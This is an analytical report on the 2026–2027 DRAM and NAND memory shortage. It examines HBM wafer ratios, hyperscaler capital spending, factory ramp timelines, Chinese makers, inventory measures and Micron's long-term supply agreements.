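HBM could account for some of this. Its price stayed flat during 2026 while the price of server DDR5 rose several-fold. TrendForce thought HBM contract prices could rise 70 to 140 percent in 2027. Some of the long-term agreements signed for other memory since the second quarter of 2026 included price ceilings.

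Using memory's share of AI spending as evidence of a shortage is partly circular. KB Securities and TrendForce need a price forecast to calculate the share for 2027, and a forecast of high prices already assumes that memory will be scarce. The prices buyers paid in 2026 are better evidence. Cloud companies kept buying as prices multiplied, so at the old prices they would have wanted far more than the makers could deliver.

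Kim Dong-won's revisions suggest how much of the 2027 total depends on price. In July he forecast AI investment of $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, with memory making up half of the 2027 figure, or $550 billion, according to Kim Hee-sun's *Semiconductor Stocks Plunged, Yet 4.2 Million Won for Hynix?* (2026). By September his 2027 forecast had risen to $741 billion for memory and $559 billion for everything else, so memory accounted for about $191 billion of the $200 billion he added. Memory makers could not have added that much output for 2027 in two months, so most of the revision must reflect higher prices. He attributed it to new revenue from AI, but if the hyperscalers had become more ambitious, they should also have planned to buy more processors and buildings.

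In the July report, Kim Dong-won also expected demand in bits to grow 17 percent for DRAM and 19 percent for NAND flash in 2027, while wafer capacity grew 7 and 4 percent. The differences are 10 and 15 points, close to the growth gap of "more than 10 percentage points" that he forecast for both in September. He may have raised his demand forecast sharply over the summer. If he did not, the September gap may compare growth in bits demanded with growth in wafers, which leaves out the additional bits that makers fit on each wafer. If makers had 7 percent more wafers and fit 10 percent more bits on each, DRAM supply would grow 17.7 percent, slightly more than the 17 percent demand growth he expected in July. Moving wafers to HBM reduces that supply growth.

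There is separate evidence that cloud companies wanted more bits. Sean Hwang of the rating agency Moody's said on 3 December that Samsung and SK Hynix had been unable all year to supply as much HBM and server DRAM as six large hyperscalers wanted, and that the hyperscalers would have invested more in 2026 without the supply constraints (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings*). The number of AI servers and the amount of memory per chip are also growing. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2026 growth in AI server shipments from 28 to nearly 31 percent, and DS Investment & Securities expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to carry at least 384 gigabytes of HBM per processor in 2027.

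High prices also give buyers a reason to reduce the memory in each system. TrendForce named three ways to do so: smaller DDR5 configurations, less HBM on future AI chips, and chips with a model's architecture built into the silicon. Cloud providers began to cut memory orders late in 2026, and TrendForce revised its forecasts in November. Its August forecast of 27 percent more server bits was an estimate of what makers could supply, and buyers who economise may not want all of that supply at the forecast prices.

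### How much of the $1.3 trillion companies have announced

None of the four largest hyperscalers had given a dollar figure for 2027 capex when they reported results in late October. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expected capex to "increase significantly", as Fitzgerald reported. The table compares their 2026 dollar guidance with the analysts' consensus for 2027 that the investment site I/O Fund published in August. The growth rates use the midpoint of each company's guidance.

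| Company | Guidance for 2026, October | Consensus for 2027, August | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $256.5 billion | 17% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $284.8 billion | 42% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $207.6 billion | 22% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $185.6 billion | 33% |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $934.5 billion | 28% |

If the four companies spend at least as much in 2027 as in 2026, their guidance accounts for about $730 billion, or 56 percent, of KB Securities' $1.3 trillion. Another $83 billion or so appears to be spending by Oracle or other builders, because KB Securities' total for 2026 exceeds the four companies' guidance by that amount. The remaining $488 billion or so is the growth that Kim Dong-won forecast for 2027, and no company had given a figure for its share of that growth.

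Some growth is nearly certain, because spending rose during 2026. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, a pace of $840 billion a year. Fitzgerald thought the four would likely spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Moody's expected more than $1 trillion from six companies, the four plus Oracle and CoreWeave, with the four accounting for 85 percent. But KB Securities' 2027 forecast would require about $1.17 trillion from the four, a quarter more than the August consensus, if they keep the 90 percent share they have of its 2026 total.

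Contracts support the growth forecasts more strongly than the guidance does. At the end of September, Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its 2026 capex, though they run over several years and include more than servers. Moody's saw little risk of cuts in 2027 because the companies had already committed or finalised a substantial part of the spending. The four companies' combined guidance also rose during 2026, from about $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion. Some of that increase was due to higher prices. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*, from May, attributes about $25 billion of Microsoft's outlook of $190 billion at the time to more expensive components.

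The companies increasingly need outside money for these plans. The combined free cash flow of the four fell 70 percent to $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Lee reported that Moody's six companies generated nearly $650 billion from their operations over the past year, half of KB Securities' total for 2027. Lee also reported that Hwang saw possible limits emerging on their ability to raise capital. S&P Global Ratings expected negative free operating cash flow at all six companies it covers in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. In July TrendForce called the effect of high memory prices on cloud providers' investment plans a key variable for 2027.

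If the companies kept their other spending plans intact, a smaller total would reduce memory spending by a larger percentage than the total. Suppose the four spend what analysts expected in August and still account for 90 percent of spending by KB Securities' group, which would put the group's total at about $1.04 trillion. If the group spends as much on everything else as in 2026, about $550 billion remains for memory. That is 70 percent more than in 2026, compared with the 128 percent increase in KB Securities' forecast. With 27 percent more bits, it would pay for an average price about a third higher than in 2026, or roughly a tenth above the end-of-2026 price if all memory prices had followed server DDR5.

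## Wafer supply: HBM4, new factories and Chinese makers

Makers plan to process more wafers in 2027 and fit more bits on each, but they also plan to use more of their wafers for HBM, which yields fewer bits per wafer. Supply growth therefore depends on how much of the new capacity goes to HBM.

### Why HBM takes three times the wafers

A die is a single chip cut from a wafer, and an HBM die is much larger than a DDR5 die that holds the same number of bits. Designers divide the memory cells on a die into banks, which the chip can read independently. An HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026), which reports a talk by the Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni at the Hot Chips conference on 23 August. Reading many banks at once requires more data paths and power wiring, which take up area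 that stores no data, as do the vertical electrodes that connect the layers. In return, an HBM3E die, from the generation before HBM4, delivers 256 gigabytes per second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die.

Makers also lose more chips when they stack them. They bond a dozen or so dies on top of a base die, which controls the stack, and a bad bond can ruin the good dies around it. If each of 12 bonds succeeds 99 percent of the time and one failure ruins the stack, the maker loses about 11 percent of its stacks. Naji's *Total Recall*, a report for the investment bank William Blair, confirms that HBM has lower yields (shares of working chips) than ordinary DRAM.

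The wafer ratio is HBM's area per bit divided by its yield (the share of that area that ends up in working products), with both measured relative to conventional DRAM. If HBM needed 2.4 times the area per bit and had 80 percent of the yield, the ratio would be 2.4/0.8, or 3. These inputs are illustrative, because the makers publish only the ratio.

The best source for the ratio is Micron. Its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5" and adds that the ratio increases with each generation of HBM. Sreeramaneni traced the factor of three to a comparison of HBM3E with DDR5, and said of newer parts that the gap was "definitely not getting better". The ratio for HBM4 should therefore be above three. S&P Global (2026) reports that Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, put it at more than three in June 2026. According to Dafinchi, which publishes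 automated summaries of company calls, Micron said in 2025 that HBM4's ratio would move towards four. Kim Dong-won's factor of three for HBM4 is probably a little low.

The ratio also assumes that the maker uses the same manufacturing process for both products. According to Dafinchi, Micron built its HBM4 on a process called 1-beta while moving its other DRAM to the newer 1-gamma. 1-gamma has a 30 percent higher bit density than 1-beta, according to a Micron call transcript in MarketBeat (2025). If HBM4 needs three times as many wafers as DDR5 on the same process, it needs 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 times as many as DDR5 on 1-gamma. Samsung avoids this increase by making HBM on its newest process, 1c.

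Tom's Hardware writes that each wafer moved to HBM removes a disproportionate share of ordinary memory from the market, which is close to Wallstreetcn's mistake about the ratio. The ratio compares how many wafers HBM and conventional DRAM need to produce the same number of bits, so moving one wafer to HBM reduces conventional DRAM output only by what that wafer would have produced.

### From 22 to 32 percent of wafers

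In late November KB Securities estimated that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would use 32 percent of their DRAM wafers for HBM in 2027, up from 22 percent in 2026, according to 金融界's *2028-29年存储过剩是伪命题？* (2026). The table applies these shares to 100 wafers in each year. It counts the bits from a conventional wafer as one unit and the bits from an HBM wafer as a third of a unit.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
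| Wafers for conventional DRAM | 78 | 68 |
| Wafers for HBM | 22 | 32 |
| Conventional bits | 78 | 68 |
| HBM bits | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| All DRAM bits | 85.3 | 78.7 |

With no other change, conventional output would fall by 13 percent. To keep it level, the number of wafers times the bits per wafer would have to grow by 14.7 percent, a factor of 78/68. Total DRAM output would fall less, because HBM replaces some of the lost bits, and keeping it level would take growth of 8.5 percent, a factor of 85.3/78.7.

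The 14.7 percent figure depends only on the wafer shares, not on the wafer ratio. The figure for total output does depend on the ratio, and rises to 9.9 percent if the ratio is four. For buyers of PCs, phones and ordinary servers, the number of wafers that makers assign to HBM therefore matters more than whether the ratio is three or four.

Memory makers assign wafers to HBM for commercial reasons, and their incentive to do so weakened in 2026. If HBM uses three times as much wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for more than three times as much per bit to earn more revenue per wafer. Naji put its price at roughly three to four times that of ordinary DRAM, and Tom's Hardware at about five times, but both multiples are probably out of date because server DDR5 prices rose several-fold during 2026 while HBM prices stayed flat. In September Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra,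 said that much higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap in gross margin between HBM and conventional DRAM (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*). This implies that HBM had been the less profitable of the two.

Makers free to choose might then have kept more wafers on DDR5, but Micron had already agreed terms for most of its 2027 HBM, and customers that have planned their AI processors around HBM cannot substitute other memory. HBM's share is almost certain to rise, though it is less certain to reach 32 percent. Each percentage point below that would leave about 1.5 percent more wafers for conventional DRAM.

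### More bits from each wafer

When memory makers convert lines to a denser process, the gain in output depends on the share of wafers they convert. If they move a third of their wafers to a process that yields 30 percent more bits per wafer, their average bits per wafer rises by 10 percent.

Micron expected 1-gamma to provide most of its DRAM bits in the second half of 2026, so part of the gain from 1-gamma will carry over into the 2027 average. Its next process, 1-delta, should bring a gain in the mid-20s percent, but EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026) reports that volume production starts only in the second half of 2027. Samsung aimed to run more than 200,000 wafers a month on 1c by the end of 2026, according to a March Korea JoongAng Daily article reposted by SemiWiki (2026). That figure includes converted lines, which add bits but no wafers, and Samsung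 will use some of the capacity for HBM.

On a June 2026 call with analysts, recorded in AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*, one speaker said the limits on supply included slower or less productive process changes, HBM's use of wafers and the need for entirely new sites. Process changes can also reduce wafer capacity. According to Dafinchi's summary, Micron's NAND capacity was about 10 percent lower at the end of its 2025 financial year because of the move to a new generation.

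### When the new factories will matter

Memory makers need more cleanroom space to process more wafers, and they had little to spare in early 2026. The table lists the main DRAM projects, with dates that the companies and Korean analysts published between December 2025 and March 2026.

| Factory | Opening | Meaningful output | Reason for the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Pyeongtaek P4 | Already running | 2027 | Samsung is converting lines and installing equipment through 2026 |
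| Samsung Pyeongtaek P5 | Building complete in first half of 2027 | Late 2028 | Work stopped in the last slump; equipment follows the building |
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | Running since 2025 | 2026–27 | SK Hynix is adding equipment in stages |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first factory | Building complete in February 2027 | Late 2027 and 2028 | Equipment arrives from the second quarter; six cleanrooms open in turn |
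| Micron Idaho, first factory | First wafers in mid-2027 | 2028 | Micron must install tools and customers must approve the chips |

Christopher Moore, a Micron vice president, explained the Idaho delay in Tom's Guide's *Someone asked me today how long the DRAM supply shortage would last* (2026). Micron broke ground there about three years before he spoke. After the factory opens, the company must still get all the tools running, and customers must test and accept the chips before buying them in volume. Swain's *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (2026) reports a similar account from Mehrotra, who said in September that a new factory's output becomes more meaningful only "a few quarters after initial output".

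Yongin is the largest addition that could still affect 2027. Its first three cleanrooms have space for 150,000 wafers a month, and SK Hynix planned to start all three that year. If production climbed evenly from zero in July to 150,000 wafers a month at the end of December, it would average only 37,500 a month over the whole year. Even that would be a fast ramp for a factory that receives its first equipment in the spring.

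M15X adds about as much. Early in 2026, the brokerage Daishin Securities expected SK Hynix to equip it for only 40,000 wafers a month that year, using about half the available space (Digital Today, 2026). By March, the expected increase was up to 70,000. If M15X added that capacity evenly through 2026, it would average 35,000 more wafers a month in 2027 than in 2026.

SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, expected world DRAM capacity to grow 4.8 percent a year to about 2 million wafers a month in 2030, which implies about 1.66 million in 2026. Yongin and M15X together would add 72,500 wafers a month to the 2026 figure, or 4.4 percent, not counting any new lines at P4 or in China. Idaho would add very little before 2028.

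The companies cannot speed this up much by spending more. Micron planned capex of about $20 billion for its 2026 financial year and $25 billion for just the first half of the next, but 鲍 reports that most of the increase will pay for buildings. Micron's second Idaho factory should be operating by the end of 2028. Its new Hiroshima factory will receive equipment only in the second half of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). Its New York site should supply chips from 2030. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to invest 800 trillion won in four more memory factories in south-western Korea. 박 reports that the government hopes to have the industrial site there ready within five years.

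Daishin saw a risk that heavy spending would bring a glut after the second half of 2027. It found that oversupply had followed when makers' capital spending stayed at about a third of revenue or more for two years. Micron's first-half budget is below that level, at about 20 percent of revenue, if second-quarter revenue matches the $61.5 billion it forecast for the first. But high prices have inflated that revenue, and the same budget would be a much larger share at 2025 prices. The risk of a glut in 2027 is small, because most of this spending cannot produce chips so soon.

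### How fast DRAM supply could grow in 2027

80 Level's *Analysts Say Global RAM Shortage Will Extend Into Next Year* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia estimate that memory production would have to grow about 12 percent a year through 2027 to keep up with demand, but was growing about 7.5 percent. The article does not specify whether this means wafers or bits. Wafers are more likely, because Micron expected the industry to ship about 20 percent more DRAM bits in 2026 and IDC forecast 16 percent, both well above 7.5 percent. Kim Dong-won's July forecast of 7 percent more DRAM wafers in 2027 is also close to Nikkei's 7.5 percent.

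80 Level also reports that the leading suppliers' output would cover only about 60 percent of demand. The growth rates alone cannot produce a shortage that large. If supply met demand at the start, then grew 7.5 percent a year for two years while demand grew 12 percent, supply would cover 92 percent of demand. Either the market was already very short at the start, or the 60 percent figure is based on everything customers asked for.

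The next table combines four estimates of wafer growth with KB Securities' HBM shares, the ratio of three and an assumed 10 percent increase in bits per wafer in 2027. Counterpoint's figure spreads its forecast of 50 percent more DRAM capacity between 2026 and 2028 evenly over the two years.

| Estimate | Growth in wafers | Growth in conventional DRAM bits | Growth in all DRAM bits |
|---|---|---|---|
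| SEMI | 4.8% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| KB Securities, July | 7% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Nikkei, if it counts wafers | 7.5% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| Counterpoint | 22% | 17.0% | 23.7% |

The first three estimates leave almost no growth for conventional DRAM. The wafers that HBM takes are also another possible explanation for the growth gap that KB Securities forecast in September. In July Kim Dong-won expected demand for DRAM bits to grow 17 percent, 8.5 points more than the 8.5 percent supply growth in the table. With an HBM ratio of four, supply would grow 7.1 percent and the gap would be 9.9 points. If he allowed for those wafers, he could have reached a gap of about 10 points without raising his demand forecast.

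Counterpoint's estimate would reverse the conclusion if the growth were spread evenly across 2027 and 2028, because supply would then grow faster than the 17 percent Kim expected for demand. The factory dates make an even spread very unlikely. If DRAM wafer supply grows 7 percent in 2027, it would have to grow 40 percent in 2028 to reach Counterpoint's total, and P5, Idaho and the rest of Yongin are due to open mostly in 2028.

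The assumption about bits per wafer is weaker than the one about factories. If makers shipped 20 percent more bits in 2026 with about 7.5 percent more wafers, average output per wafer rose about 12 percent, even after the losses to HBM. Repeating that rise in 2027 would require a larger gain from denser processes than the table assumes. With 7 percent more wafers and 20 percent more bits on each, total DRAM supply would grow 18 percent and conventional DRAM 12 percent, enough to match the demand growth Kim expected in July.

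Supply growth in the low 20 percent range, as Daishin forecast in September, would require an even larger increase in bits per wafer. EconoTimes reports a Micron figure in the same range for growth in DRAM bit shipments in both 2027 and 2028. With KB Securities' HBM shares and 7 percent more wafers, growth of 22 percent would require 24 percent more bits per wafer. To achieve that, makers would have to move about four-fifths of their wafers within a year to a process that is 30 percent denser. So these forecasts are probably based on more new wafers than KB Securities assumed in July, or on a smaller shift to HBM.

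### CXMT and YMTC

The main objection to a forecast based on the three big companies' wafers is that it omits Chinese makers. KB Securities' HBM shares leave out CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes mostly NAND flash, though both were expanding quickly in 2026. Choi Jeong-dong, a senior vice president at TechInsights, expected CXMT to put its new capacity into DDR and low-power DRAM rather than HBM for the time being, according to 박. That would add supply of the kinds of memory that the three big companies are giving up.

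CXMT makes enough DRAM to affect world supply. It earned 9.5 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, although Tom's Guide described both Chinese companies as tiny. At the industry's average revenue per wafer, that share would equal about 160,000 of the 1.66 million wafers a month implied by SEMI's forecast. CXMT's actual capacity is probably higher, because it sells little HBM and its older processes put fewer bits on each wafer.

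Suppose CXMT supplies 10 percent of the world's conventional DRAM bits and increases its output by 30 percent in 2027, while all other makers increase theirs by the 2.6 percent in the table. World supply of conventional DRAM would then grow 5.3 percent, about twice as fast as without CXMT's expansion. To close a growth gap of 10 percentage points by itself, CXMT would have to roughly double its output in a year.

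The extra chips would not reach all buyers equally. TechInsights put CXMT's share of the Chinese DRAM market at about 30 percent and YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market at nearly 40 percent, while both had virtually no share in North America. Dan Kim, the firm's strategy chief, called such an extreme difference between markets unprecedented. The two companies were looking for American customers, but the hyperscalers driving the shortage were not yet buying much from them. Some consumer device makers were more willing to buy. A marketing director at the Taiwanese PC maker Acer told Tom's Guide early in 2026 that the company was looking at several smaller memory suppliers, which the site took to mean CXMT and YMTC.

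Chinese output can also help foreign buyers indirectly. When a Chinese phone maker switches from Samsung to CXMT, Samsung can sell those chips to someone else. There is plenty of room for such switches, since CXMT's share is about 30 percent and other makers still supply most of the DRAM sold in China. But a switch frees chips only if the phone maker would otherwise have obtained them. If it was short of memory, CXMT's chips just fill its own unmet demand. Samsung might also move the spare wafers to HBM or server modules, and Choi thought Chinese expansion would push the Korean companies in that direction.

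The relief should therefore reach PCs and phones first, especially in China, and American data centres only slowly. It could still lower ordinary DRAM prices before the HBM shortage eases. Choi expected price competition in standard products to intensify as Chinese output grew.

The supply-side case for a worsening shortage is much weaker for NAND flash than for DRAM. HBM uses no NAND wafers, so it doesn't reduce NAND output. TrendForce forecasts 25–30 percent more NAND bits in 2027, and KB Securities expected in July that makers would have 4 percent more wafers. Together, these forecasts mean that makers would need 20–25 percent more bits per wafer. They can achieve much of this by stacking more layers of cells on each chip. Micron's next generation, G11, has more than 400 layers and a target of twice the current generation's bit density, but it enters volume production only in the second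 half of 2027. YMTC's expansion would reduce the gain needed from denser chips.

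## Inventories: what "fewer than ten days" measures

If makers cannot produce enough memory in 2027, they and their customers can use chips they already hold. Kim Dong-won estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix had fewer than ten days of stock in the third quarter of 2026. Two days after he published, the Korean press reported, citing the companies' accounts, that their semiconductor inventories had grown by nearly 13 trillion won in half a year. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

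### Finished chips and unfinished wafers

Days of inventory are stock divided by daily shipments, so a maker with 90 million finished chips that ships 10 million a day has nine days of inventory. If it raises shipments to 12.5 million a day with the same stock, it has 7.2 days. *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026) reported that SK Hynix expected its DRAM shipments to grow by a percentage in the mid-20s from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. When shipments are growing, dividing by expected shipments gives a lower number than dividing by past shipments.

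The figure depends even more on which chips the analyst counts. A wafer spends months in production. If production takes 100 days, the factory always contains 100 days of output, however empty the warehouse is. The maker in the example then has nine days of inventory if the analyst counts only finished chips, or 109 if unfinished ones are included. Neither number includes chips that customers have bought but not yet used.

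Kim Dong-won almost certainly counted only finished chips, because unfinished wafers alone would amount to far more than ten days of inventory. His warning about the depletion of "memory products available for sale", as Financial News translated it, also suggests this. The newspaper did not report his method or the mix of products behind the estimate.

Ten days of shipments is 2.7 percent of a year's shipments. In the hypothetical market that started in balance at 100 units and was 10 units short a year later, the makers' ten days of stock would cover 2.7 of the 10 missing units, and they could use that stock only once.

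### From five weeks to under ten days

KB Securities had published similar estimates a year earlier. On 30 September 2025 it estimated that the three big DRAM makers held about three weeks of stock on average, down from five in early July, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Supply Shortage... Ample Room for Further Share Price Growth*. The article gives the decrease as 33 percent, but a fall from five weeks to three is 40 percent, so the brokerage probably rounded the weeks. Soon afterwards SK Hynix's DDR5 stock was down to about two weeks, according to Saleem (2025), *SK Hynix DDR5 Inventory Down To Just 2 Weeks!*. The company described this as a "produce-and-ship" level.

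| Date | Stock | Products and makers | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 2025 | 5 weeks | DRAM, average of the three big makers | KB Securities |
| September 2025 | 3 weeks | DRAM, average of the three big makers | KB Securities |
| Late 2025 | 2 weeks | DDR5, SK Hynix | SK Hynix |
| Late 2025 | 4–5 weeks | NAND flash, SK Hynix | SK Hynix |
| January 2026 | 6 weeks | DRAM, Samsung | Hankyung, a Korean newspaper |
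| Third quarter of 2026 | under 10 days | Memory, Samsung and SK Hynix | KB Securities |

These figures do not form a single series. The first two include Micron and the last does not. The last also seems to cover NAND flash, which SK Hynix held in larger quantities than DDR5 in late 2025. In January, SK Hynix said its NAND stock had fallen to a level comparable with its DRAM stock, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026).

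The same article's figure of six weeks for Samsung is harder to interpret. It was twice the average that KB Securities had given for the three makers four months earlier, although the shortage had become much worse since then. Hankyung compared it with a usual 10 to 12 weeks, so it may have used a broader definition of stock that includes some unfinished chips. By that definition, Samsung's stock had fallen by about half. KB Securities' estimates also show stock falling, but at a different level.

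HBM may also have lowered the average. Makers produce it to order and have little reason to store it, so its growing share of output reduces days of inventory even if the stock of ordinary DRAM stays the same.

The fall in the makers' inventories from five weeks of shipments to ten days released about 25 days of shipments, or 7 percent of a year's. The makers seem to have sold most of that before the end of 2025. The last part of the fall, from two weeks to ten days, released only about 1 percent, so selling old stock added little to supply in 2026, and the makers can expect it to add almost nothing in 2027.

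### What the half-year accounts contain

SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division together held inventories of 56.0 trillion won at the end of June 2026, up from 43.1 trillion at the end of 2025, according to Financial News' *Production Rises Amid AI Boom* (2026). Inventories had risen by only 1.84 trillion in the previous half-year. The newspaper reported how much of the latest increase was unfinished products, and the remainder is calculated by subtraction. The table is in trillions of won.

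| | Samsung's chip division | SK Hynix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the first half of 2026 | 9.25 | 3.70 | 12.95 |
| Unfinished products | 7.64 | 1.87 | 9.51 |
| Everything else | 1.61 | 1.82 | 3.44 |

Unfinished products account for 73 percent of the increase, and they can build up even when no finished chips are left unsold. Suppose a maker starts 10,000 wafers a day and each takes 100 days, so a million are in production. If it starts 11,000 a day and a shift towards HBM lengthens the average to 120 days, it has 1.32 million in production, almost a third more, and may still sell every chip the day it is finished. Jonghwan Lee, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, told the newspaper that steady production under long-term contracts can increase unfinished inventory in this way. Samsung's memory lines ran at 100 percent of their available time from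 January to September, according to its third-quarter filing, as reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026).

The accounts also value stock at what it cost to make, which in 2026 was a small fraction of its selling price. In the third quarter SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion, so its operating costs were 21.3 trillion, or 0.23 trillion a day. Ten days of finished chips would sell for about 11.4 trillion won but appear in the accounts at no more than 2.3 trillion. Even if Samsung's memory costs were twice as high, ten days of stock at both companies would come to about 7 trillion, an eighth of the 56 trillion they reported, so the reported total is compatible with very low stocks of finished chips.

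SK Hynix's "everything else" is harder to reconcile with Kim Dong-won's estimate. It grew by 1.82 trillion won in the first half, equal to nearly eight days of the company's third-quarter costs. If that increase were all finished chips, it would take up most of his ten days before counting anything SK Hynix held at the start of the year. Either a good part of it was raw materials, or SK Hynix sold stock over the summer, between the date of the accounts and the period of his estimate. The company had said in January that it expected its DRAM stock to shrink further in the second half, which supports the second explanation.

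Samsung's figures are less informative about memory because its chip division also makes logic chips, some of them for other companies. Part of the increase in its reported inventory may also come from a smaller allowance for stock that could lose value, which balance sheets normally subtract from inventory. Samsung's allowance fell from 5.84 to 5.26 trillion won, which would raise reported inventory by up to 0.58 trillion won even if the company held no more chips than before.

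Micron makes only memory and reports finished goods separately. Between the end of November 2025 and the end of May 2026, its inventory of unfinished products grew by $768 million and its inventory of finished goods fell by $521 million. Kim Dong-won's estimate implies the same pattern for the Korean companies, though he did not include Micron. Samsung and SK Hynix do not report finished memory separately, so their accounts are only indirect evidence. They are consistent with "fewer than ten days" but do not confirm it.

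### Whether customers are hoarding

Low stock at the makers could also mean that the chips have moved to their customers' warehouses. In a shortage, buyers have good reason to order more than they need. 박 reported in mid-September that the main memory makers were meeting only about 60 percent of customers' demand. A buyer who needs 100 modules and expects to receive 60 percent of any order has to order 167. If customers had inflated their orders by a third on average, the makers were meeting 80 percent of what customers needed.

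Long waits increase outstanding orders even when buyers order only what they need. By September 2026 buyers were waiting up to 52 weeks for large server DDR5 modules, compared with the usual six, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK하이닉스, 3분기 190조 육박...또 사상 최대*. A company that installs 100 modules a week has 600 on order when delivery takes six weeks and 5,200 when it takes 52. Kim Dong-won cited the 52-week wait as a sign that the shortage of conventional DRAM would last. The wait shows that supply was very tight, but the orders that build up because of it are weak evidence of how much memory buyers will use.

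Some buyers did order twice. TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 1Q26* cites "double booking" and a severe imbalance between supply and demand as reasons for record contract prices for data-centre SSDs. In January 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron tightened their checks on orders and asked customers to disclose their end customers and order volumes, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by TrendForce. These checks make it harder for a distributor to invent demand, but they do much less to stop a hyperscaler from ordering early, because it is its own end customer and can truthfully name a data centre it will not open for a year.

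권 reported that by October SK Hynix was telling investors it looked not only at what customers said they wanted but also at their finances, their ability to raise money and the readiness of their other suppliers. The other suppliers matter because customers don't yet need memory for servers that lack processors or a building to house them.

Other behaviour suggests that much of the need was real. Nikkei Asia found manufacturers buying old devices from company warehouses to salvage the memory chips. SK Hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply, and that some were moving from stacks of 12 chips to stacks of eight to equip more AI processors with the same number of bits (권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"*). SK Hynix benefits from presenting demand as strong, and "more than twice" may well be inflated. But a buyer with a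 large hoard of HBM would have little reason to redesign its products to use less of it.

The clearest signs of stockpiling are in NAND flash. TrendForce reported in July 2026 that NAND makers had fairly lean inventories, while module makers such as Adata, which buy chips and assemble them into RAM sticks and drives, had built up larger ones. In November it found high inventories at Chinese cloud companies too. These companies could not get enough AI processors, and they cut their SSD orders for 2027 by more than American companies increased theirs, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). Distributors were trying to clear their stock, and spot prices had dropped by more than 20 percent. Makers of consumer devices still held memory bought at lower prices, which TrendForce expected them to use up in 2027.

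Customers' stocks of memory can change the market quickly. Suppose customers use 100 units a year and buy an extra four weeks' supply in 2026, for a total of 107.7 units. If they use up the extra stock in 2027, they buy only 92.3 units that year, 14 percent less, even though their use hasn't changed. A swing of that size across the whole market would more than cancel a growth gap of 10 percentage points, and low stock at the makers would give no warning of it.

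DRAM had not turned in this way by early December. Chinese cloud companies cut some orders for server DRAM that long-term agreements did not cover, but North American buyers took up those chips, 권 reported. TrendForce also found that North American cloud companies ordered more server modules in the third quarter after negotiating their long-term agreements, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. They may have needed the modules for servers they were about to switch on, or wanted a reserve in case deliveries fell short. Sales figures look the same in both cases, and TrendForce's findings do not include how many weeks of DRAM these companies hold.

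## Output already sold, and who goes short

Memory makers have so few finished chips in stock that in 2027 they can deliver only about what they produce that year. By the autumn of 2026 they had promised most of that output to large customers, often under five-year agreements. These agreements largely determine who goes without if there are too few chips.

### How a long-term agreement works

A quarterly contract sets the price and quantity for three months. The buyer can order less the next quarter, and in a shortage the maker can charge more or deliver less. A long-term agreement fixes quantities for years ahead and usually limits how far the price can move.

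Micron has given the fullest public account of its terms in *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, the transcript of its June call with investors, which describes the first 16 agreements. Most run from 2026 to the end of 2030, and those with car suppliers generally run for three years. The customer commits to a volume for each year on a take-or-pay basis, so it must pay whether or not it takes the chips. In the largest agreements, the two sides negotiate the price every quarter within a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling for existing products is the market price in the second quarter of 2026, and newer products such as DDR6 will cost more.

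Suppose the ceiling is $100 and the floor $45. If the market price rises to $120, the customer pays $100. If it falls to $70, the customer pays $70, and if it falls to $30, the customer pays $45. A customer that committed to 1,000 units and needs only 600 still pays for 1,000.

Micron does not disclose the price floor, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It put the minimum revenue from 14 of the agreements at about $100 billion over the remaining four and a half years, or $22 billion a year. All 16 agreements cover about a quarter of its revenue. Micron forecast revenue of $50 billion for the summer quarter, and at that rate the agreements would bring in about $50 billion a year. The floor would then be about 44 percent of mid-2026 prices. Krish Sankar, an analyst on the call, arrived at a similar ratio, with a floor of about $700 for a server module then selling for $1,500. At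 Micron's forecast gross margin of 86 percent, a chip that sells for $100 costs $14 to make, so at $44 the margin would still be 68 percent. This is consistent with Micron's statement that margins at the floor would be well above any past peak. Sankar put the past peak at about 62 percent.

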